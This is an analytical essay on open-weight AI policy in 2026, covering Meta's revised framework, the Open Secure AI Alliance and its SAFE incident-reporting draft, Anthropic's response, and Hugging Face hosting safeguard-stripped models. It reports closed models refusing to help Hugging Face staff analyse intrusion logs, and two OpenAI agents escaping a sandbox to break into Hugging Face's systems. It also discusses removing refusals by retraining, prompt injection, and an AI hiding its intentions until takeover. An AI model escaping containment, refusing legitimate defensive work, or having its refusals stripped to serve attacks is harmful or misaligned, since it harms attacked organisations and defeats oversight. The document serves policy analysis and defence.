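Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The change log records that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than this suggests, although the new wording does make release sound like the normal outcome. The 2025 version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and the new version still forbids Meta to deploy a High model until it has done so.

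The revision is stricter in other respects. A model now counts as High if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in it, whereas a unique enabler is "an essential controlling factor". The scenario about corporate networks now requires the target to follow only typical security practice, rather than the best. Meta also added loss of control as a category of risk, which answers part of the Center for AI Policy's criticism.

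Meta changed the baseline too. In 2025 an outcome qualified for the framework only if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. The new baseline is what people could achieve without general-purpose AI. This is a good answer to the worry that many small increases in risk add up, because the baseline no longer rises with each new model. But the revision is inconsistent, because it defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who may use the internet and "existing AI models", so a company could still test a new model against a rising baseline.

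Meta now assumes that attackers can change an open-weight model's behaviour through further training. It says that before releasing weights, it will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate its maximum capability, which is essentially OpenAI's method. If Meta applies this policy strictly, it should keep any model rated High closed. To release the weights of such a model, Meta would need safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate even after hostile training, and research has produced none that reliably do this.

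In Meta's example of an acceptable result, however, a model tested on requests related to biological weapons must give refusals or other safe answers at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. These minimums could be sensible for a chatbot that Meta hosts and monitors, though 40% is low even there. They are little help in judging the safety of a model whose refusals the user can remove. Meta says it may require more in riskier contexts, but it doesn't say how much more for open weights.

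#### Who decides

Under the revision, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, assigns the risk level and approves the deployment. Staff can confidentially report violations to an internal governance team and the same two officials. Meta's board oversees compliance in general. This is clearer than an unnamed "leadership team", but everyone in the chain belongs to the company that wants to launch the model. The promise to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release is a bigger improvement, since it would let outsiders see the evidence.

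Mark Zuckerberg has made conflicting statements about outside control. In an August 2026 essay, he proposed involving an independent board in safety governance, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026). Meta and OpenAI also signed a voluntary White House accord that year, which provides for internal and external audits (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). But in September Zuckerberg said it was up to each company to ensure that its technology was safe (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). An outside auditor would meet the critics' objections only if it could delay a release.

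### Meta keeps its strongest model closed

Meta no longer routinely publishes its best weights. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Zuckerberg, who had called open source necessary for a good future with AI, now wanted Meta to be careful about what it opened. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta would open versions of its next models but keep some of the largest proprietary. Two days later, Meta launched the first of them, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). It returned to open weights in August with a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg campaigned for American open models to beat Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). In September, it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

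On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, called this a change of direction, though it was only a partial one. Meta described the model as the most capable open-weight model from the United States but, according to the news site AiSeek (2026), also said that it fell short of Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier.

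There is no public sign that Meta kept Muse Wonder or the other closed models closed because of the framework. Axios interpreted Meta's strategy as a commercial hedge, open enough to attract developers and closed where the biggest models give it an advantage over competitors. A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for keeping a model closed, but if it did so for profit, it could release the model when that becomes more profitable.

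Muse Spark Open was also the first large test of the new rules for open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received additional safety training because open weights carry particular risks, that the results show "strong safeguards", and that the model met the framework's thresholds. Those safeguards help deployers, but the announcement doesn't mention how the model performs after hostile training, which is the relevant result for attackers. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". A late report does little harm when a model is closed, but these weights were already public, and Meta was advertising that the model could run on two desktop computers. An outsider who found a serious error in the report could not have stopped the release.

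### The Centre for Future Generations' conditions

Özcan and colleagues wanted demonstrated safety to replace each company's judgement as the basis for openness. They proposed that stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and shared thresholds for release should reinforce one another.

They asked developers that release powerful weights to invest just as seriously in making them hard to misuse. They knew researchers had criticised existing safeguards for damaging useful abilities or failing under attack, but thought it "far too early" to dismiss them. Later evidence doesn't refute this, but it gives little reason to rely on such safeguards for a release in the near future.

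Resilience means making an attack harder to carry out even with a capable model. Özcan and colleagues suggest that companies that make DNA to order should screen requests more rigorously, and that power grids and nuclear facilities should meet tougher cybersecurity standards. Specialist bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could exchange information with government AI safety institutes. Resilience is the most dependable part of the proposal because its defences, like the email scanners Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, work whichever model the attacker uses, but they are expensive and slow to put in place.

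The thresholds would work in tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In high-stakes fields, developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Özcan and colleagues say that this would need careful new design, and the leak of the first LLaMA model supports them. They don't specify how capable a model must be to enter each tier. That is understandable, since Meta could not put a number on "significant" help either, but developers and regulators would need numerical thresholds to settle disagreements using a shared standard.

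### What Chinese developers did before release

A shared threshold would also need the cooperation of Chinese developers. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. But Axios reported in April that Alibaba had kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary, and described this, like Meta's policy, as part of a wider retreat from openness.

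There is little public evidence of how the makers of the leading Chinese open-weight models tested them for dangerous abilities before releasing them in 2026. No study like OpenAI's seems to have appeared for any of them, though the companies may have done more than they have published. Z.AI described one precaution, the gradual release of GLM-5.3, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A gradual release can give a developer time to notice problems, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the model after modifying it.

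Safety researchers had already criticised this silence in 2025. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues wrote that the two companies might also have judged their models safe, but that without a common standard "we can only take their word for it". They said that China's 2023 rules on generative AI, as they stood at the time, covered both open and closed models but dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

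By September 2026 the discussion had partly moved from how Chinese companies test their models to whether anyone could restrain those companies. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers were unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users, since capable ones were already freely available. "What's the alternative?" he asked. This is a serious argument against one country acting alone, but a less convincing reason not to test, because a government or hospital that has to prepare for attacks needs to know what the available models can do, whoever made them.

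A lack of testing in one country also weakens testing in another. When a company compares its own release with models that are already public, each powerful model that another developer publishes without a safety case makes the next release look less dangerous. All three open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison were Chinese.

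## July to December 2026: the Open Secure AI Alliance and its reception

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. American officials were already discussing how to restrict Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, effectively barring American companies from using their models without a licence. Now Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation.

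American companies that build on open-weight models, or sell the hardware to run them, had reason to worry, and they responded with an open letter and a new coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, disclosed in mid-July that an intruder had got into part of its systems. Gil reported in *Hugging Face* (2026) that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software, letting the intruder run code on one of its servers. Hugging Face said an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. Muncaster reported in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment.

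Hugging Face's staff first tried to use closed AI models to work out what the agents had done. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these models treated the questions as part of an attack and refused to answer. A record of a break-in consists largely of the intruder's commands, which a filter built to detect hacking will tend to flag no matter who submits them. Narayanan and Kapoor had described a similar difficulty with phishing emails in 2024. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own servers, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

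Supporters of open weights emphasized this. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that he was glad to have "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". Red Hat, an open-source software company, pointed out that the attack had come from closed models and the remedy from an open one. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, wrote in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that the defenders had succeeded "only because of their access to open models".

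"Only" is probably too strong. Skilled staff could presumably have gone through the records themselves, though much more slowly, and a closed provider could offer verified security teams a version with looser filters. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for one. The incident is good evidence that defenders can be worse off if they depend entirely on closed models. It was also relevant to the debate in Washington, because GLM 5.2 is Chinese and a ban on American companies using it might have kept Hugging Face from running it.

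The GLM 5.2 case is weaker evidence that open weights make the world safer overall. The model was useful because no outside provider could stop it from answering, and an intruder with a private copy would have the same advantage.

### The letter of 24 July

The open letter appeared on 24 July. Its first version, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with organising the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

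Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had not. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatories on 27 July, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy from August, lists about 270.

The signatories conceded more than Meta had in 2023, when it launched Purple Llama without discussing people who remove safeguards. The companies now wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that prohibition was nevertheless the wrong response, for three reasons:

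- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks.
- Closed models can also fail or leak, sometimes without outsiders noticing, and dependence on a few providers creates single points of failure.
- When anyone can examine a model, more people can find its flaws and develop safeguards for it.

The argument about defenders is the best of these, and the events at Hugging Face had just illustrated it. The point about closed models is true, but it only shows that both kinds of model have risks. The claim about safeguards is right for research, since much of the work on durable safeguards, and the independent comparisons of guard models, depended on open weights. However, a safeguard invented after a release protects only the people who install it. The signatories compared open models with open-source software, as Zuckerberg had in 2023,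 but did not address Seger and colleagues' objection that nobody can make users of a flawed model switch to a corrected one.

They also wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for a product the maker can recall, but by the time someone has demonstrated harm from an open-weight model, it is on thousands of private machines. NTIA had warned in 2024 that evidence for withholding a model might arrive only after its release.

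In the letter, the signatories mainly asked the government to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and distinguish ordinary distillation from theft. They did not promise to do anything themselves, such as testing a model with its safeguards removed before releasing it.

### The alliance and its tools

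Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with 36 other organisations. It is separate from the AI Alliance of 2023, although IBM and Hugging Face, among others, have belonged to both. By 4 August the new alliance had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Most members are security firms, cloud companies or makers of business software. A few, such as Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, develop open-weight models.

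Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join at the launch, and The Stack reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside. Meta signed the letter, but it isn't among the alliance's founders or on the longer list of members that Nvidia published later. Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models had prompted much of the debate, are also missing from both lists. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* does, however, list Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as backers of Akrites, a related Linux Foundation project that coordinates the repair of flaws in important open-source programs.

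Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* set out the alliance's mission to give defenders everywhere open tools "they can trust and control". It extended Meta's 2024 system-level view of safety to agents. Nvidia wrote that safety depends on the "full agent stack" of identity, permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation, not just on whether the weights are open.

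#### An agent written as ordinary code

Nvidia's main new contribution at the launch was a research framework called NOOA, short for NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agents. Developers often build an agent from long written prompts and loosely connected pieces of software, which makes it hard to check what a change will do. With NOOA, a developer writes the agent as a class in the programming language Python. A class is a standard way of packaging data with the operations that use it. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) explains how the parts correspond:

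| Part of the Python class | Role in the agent |
|---|---|
| Methods (operations) | What the agent is able to do |
| Fields (stored data) | What it keeps track of |
| Docstrings (written descriptions) | The prompts for the language model |
| Type annotations (rules about data) | Contracts that inputs and results should meet |

Suppose a company wants an agent to sort software bug reports. The developer could write a method called "rate_severity", describe in its docstring how to judge a bug, and require the result to be "low", "medium" or "high". If the model produced a paragraph of advice instead, the program could reject it. The developer could also test the method on fifty old reports after every change, as programmers already do with ordinary code, and compare versions of the agent line by line.

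This is useful engineering that should make an agent's mistakes easier to find, whatever the agent's purpose. It would presumably also help someone test an agent built to break into computers.

#### What the other members brought

Much of what the other members offered at the launch already existed. HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let a system verify the identity of a program or agent cryptographically. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for weights that prevents a downloaded file from running hidden code. IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed software patches. Microsoft's MDASH system uses several agents to look for bugs, debate them and prove that they are exploitable. SpaceXAI had published the code of its programming agent and said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models.

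Nvidia's list of 4 August was much longer. It included NeMo Guardrails, which dates from 2023, and Mistral's guard model Shieldstral, released that day. Some of the tools were already in serious use. Uber had published key parts of a system that monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 of its devices. Uber's use of the system is better evidence of practical value than the AI Alliance had for its evaluation software, but it doesn't show how many other companies have adopted the tools.

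The permission controls are probably the most important advance over Purple Llama. They help against prompt injection, which Willison had accused Meta of neglecting in 2023. Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do, and Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about what it may do. With such tools, a company could allow an email assistant to read the inbox but send messages only to colleagues. If a hidden instruction tricked the model into forwarding private emails to a stranger, the rule would still block the message.

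### How SAFE would work

On 4 August the Linux Foundation published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, through which organisations would report accidents involving AI agents and learn from them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to the draft. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness would serve as the "flight recorder" because it has a view of everything the agent does (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026).

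Members would have to report three kinds of event: an AI system getting into someone else's computers without permission, a breach of confidential information, and an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. Good intentions would not exempt a member from reporting, so a member whose agent attacked a real system it believed was part of a simulation would still have to report the attack.

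The procedure is easiest to see by applying it to the Hugging Face break-in, on the assumption that OpenAI had been a member:

1. OpenAI would preserve the evidence, including the agents' prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.
2. It would notify Hugging Face as soon as possible.
3. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
4. Where appropriate, it would publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days.
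5. It would report on its repairs within 90 days.

SAFE's reviewers would then look for failed controls, including any that a cloud company or other partner had undermined. For such accidents, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing network connections by default, listing the targets an agent may approach, having someone independent check the isolation, and stopping the agent automatically if its permitted scope is unclear. SAFE could publish the lessons as tests, detection rules or model configurations that other companies could apply directly, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

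The proposal is well designed for handling accidents. Its deadlines are specific, its rules would apply equally to open and closed models, and a configuration that blocks a known failure is more useful than a general warning. Its weak point is the incentive to report. The draft has no safe harbour (legal protection for companies that disclose damaging facts about themselves), and the Linux Foundation says SAFE is not meant to focus on blame or enforcement. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". Companies can easily support the proposal before they have to report an embarrassing accident, though security companies do tend to share information about threats.

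#### Governance

Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. The foundation has long hosted projects on which competitors cooperate, so the move should reassure members who didn't want Nvidia to control their work. The announcements do not describe a charter with binding duties, penalties for breaking the rules, or an outside body that reviews members' models.

The draft would give SAFE its own governance, with independent representatives from across the AI industry and its users, and would prevent any one vendor from controlling the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". In September, SAFE was still a request for comments on the alliance's website (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*), and by early December there was no public sign that members had adopted it.

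According to the same website, members can help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators. Nvidia had argued at the launch that "blanket restrictions" on open models would weaken defence, so this coalition, like the AI Alliance, combines technical work with advocacy. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many such initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in. That may well be part of the motive, but governments could also use SAFE's draft as a starting point if they wanted to require incident reports.

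### Whether the alliance makes released weights harder to misuse

In its launch announcement, Nvidia acknowledged the old objection that people can modify open models to remove their guardrails. It called this risk real and wrote that the right response is to combine openness with "strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation".

| What members offer | Use to a careful deployer | Effect on someone misusing a private copy |
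|---|---|---|
| Identity, isolation and permission controls | Limits what an agent can reach | None, because that person sets the permissions |
| Guard models and rails | Blocks harmful messages | None, because they are optional |
| Scanners that find software flaws | Finds flaws to repair | Indirect: fewer flaws to exploit, but attackers can use open scanners too |
| Cognition's tests of models derived from open ones | Shows which risks need further training | None that lasts, because more training can reverse the repair |
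| SAFE | Spreads lessons from accidents | Indirect: potential victims may be better protected |

None of these contributions makes the weights resist modification. Cognition, which makes programming agents, comes closest. Its tests measure how trustworthy a model built on open weights is, and it found that further training can reduce the risks. That should help a deployer who is worried about a base model from an unfamiliar developer. But users can train this protection away, as they can with refusal training.

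Some alliance members could work on the problem. EleutherAI, which worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the main experiment in filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, is on Nvidia's later list of members. But the alliance's contributions do not include filtering or tamper-resistant training. Members also do not promise to test a model after hostile training, as OpenAI did in 2025, or to withhold one above a certain level of risk.

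Gene Moody, a technology executive at the security company Action1, raised a familiar objection the day after the launch, telling Muncaster that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are "just another layer of software" that people can remove, retrain or replace. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, wanted the leading closed developers to take part, and he wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions.

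The alliance's real answer to Moody is to strengthen the defences of potential victims. A company that repairs a flaw before an attacker reaches it is safer whichever model the attacker uses, even if the attacker has removed the model's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for such defences in 2024, and the alliance has done more than Purple Llama to supply them. The approach depends on defenders repairing flaws faster than attackers exploit them, so hospitals and small businesses that are slow to install updates would benefit least.

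It also applies only to computer security. Safety researchers have worried since 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons, and the alliance offers no defence against that. The only item on Nvidia's August list that deals with biology is BioNeMo, a family of open models for healthcare and the life sciences.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his worries about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

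He did think that open weights could carry a higher risk than closed models, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He proposed compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover dangers in hacking and biology and problems with the model's own behaviour. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation.

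Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had been a little more cautious, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they also wrote without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability". Amodei's example shows why this can't be assumed for every subject. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

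The disagreement is therefore partly about which danger to plan for. In computer security, a defender with the same model as the attacker can find the same flaws and may be able to repair them within days. If an attacker used a model to design a new pathogen, a defender might use one to design a vaccine just as quickly, but people would still have to test, make and distribute the vaccine.

Anthropic's position has gaps too. Amodei did not address his opponents' best example, the closed models that had refused to help Hugging Face. He also didn't say what should happen to a model that fails the test. A closed developer could add filters and monitoring, but an open developer would have no equally reliable remedy. If regulators tested models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, compulsory testing could therefore amount to a ban on releasing the most capable open weights.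 Amodei mentioned one possible solution, the work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training selected abilities in separate modules. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought that China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

Anthropic had a commercial interest, since strong free models compete with the ones it sells, but so did Google and OpenAI, which signed the letter. The two sides also overlapped more than their statements suggested. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the American government to support international tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

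### Waiting for the first disaster

Some supporters of open weights suspected that people worried about AI takeover were behind the talk of restrictions. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers among those people, replied in August with *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none for which opposing open weights was a central cause. This matches how little such organisations had said about the AI Alliance.

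Alexander accepted the objection about safeguards in full, writing that anyone could retrain a released model to hack "all day long". He expected governments to eventually ban powerful open weights, but he advised safety advocates not to campaign for a ban. In politics, he argued, people usually resist measures to prevent a disaster, then react strongly after the first one. He wanted advocates to use their limited influence only on dangers for which waiting until the first small disaster would be too late.

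Alexander considered a takeover by a superintelligent AI such a danger, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thought open weights added little to this risk, since the best closed models were about six months ahead and would give some warning. He did not put criminal hacking in the same category, because he expected it to lead to billions of dollars in damage, then panic, then a ban, well before the internet collapsed. He applied the same reasoning to biological attacks, which have mostly killed nobody. He argued that AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, and that a government would react to the first deaths.

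Alexander himself identified the main weakness, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack between those two points. As a rough illustration with invented rates, suppose effectiveness doubled every three months. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or a little over two years. If someone attempted an attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in that period would be only about 36%, so there would probably be no warning. Alexander thought that better AI would also make attempts more frequent. At one attempt a year, the chance rises to about 89%.

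Alexander gave less attention to the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. A ban after the first disaster would stop law-abiding companies from publishing stronger models, but criminals would keep the ones already released. This may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders would use better models to repair the flaws that the old ones can find, but it is much less reassuring for biology. Alexander's argument is a good reason for safety organisations to choose their campaigns carefully, but a weaker one for a developer to release a model it has found to be dangerous.

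### What the hosts of models enforce

People without technical skill can get a model with no safeguards by downloading one that someone else has modified. The sites that host modified models could make this harder, and the largest test of whether they will has involved an alliance member.

On 11 November, Transformer, whose 2024 essay had called Meta's safeguards a fiction, published *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Stokel-Walker (2026) found that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and that many were still there. Finding one takes little more than a search. The count doesn't measure how often people use these models or how capable they are, and it omits any that their makers didn't label.

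Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of those things. The developer of a program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and a security team that has run into refusals like those Hugging Face encountered in July might want such a model. Whether the policy prohibits one therefore depends on the uploader's purpose, which is hard for a host to judge.

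In practice, Hugging Face seems to have judged models by how they were labelled, and to have done so inconsistently. In early October it took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered other models without safeguards, including another version of the same underlying model, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders were still advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model but not the others.

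Hugging Face's record with images was no better. In July the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of the nine top image tools it tested on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026). Only 3% of the tools had any moderation, a figure presumably based on a larger sample. Uncertainty about purpose is a weaker excuse here, because fake sexual images of real people have no comparable defensive use.

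Removing a model from one site would not stop a determined criminal, who could modify a model privately or find a copy elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted this but told Stokel-Walker that there was a difference between criminals doing the work themselves and a site distributing the results to everyone. He is right that the difference matters. Although a host can't restore a model's safeguards, it can decide whether people who lack the skill to remove them can download the modified model in one click. The potential harm is also growing. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of Anthropic tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed.

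George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, warned at a conference in Barcelona that month that nearly frontier-level ability was now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He told Transformer that models with their safeguards removed were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike was one of the first 25 signatories of the July letter, a founder of the alliance and a contributor to the SAFE draft. It also sells protection against hackers, so Kurtz has a commercial reason to describe the threat vividly. His warning is consistent with the letter, whose signatories had said that attackers with advanced AI were a reason to equip defenders, but the alliance's tools don't remove the danger he described.

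The alliance calls for "clear rules against malicious misuse", so hosting rules would be an obvious subject for it. Hugging Face is a founding member and helped draft SAFE, but neither SAFE nor the published list of contributions includes a standard for which modified models a site should refuse. Nvidia may soon be able to set one directly, because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, including payments to keep employees. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever*.
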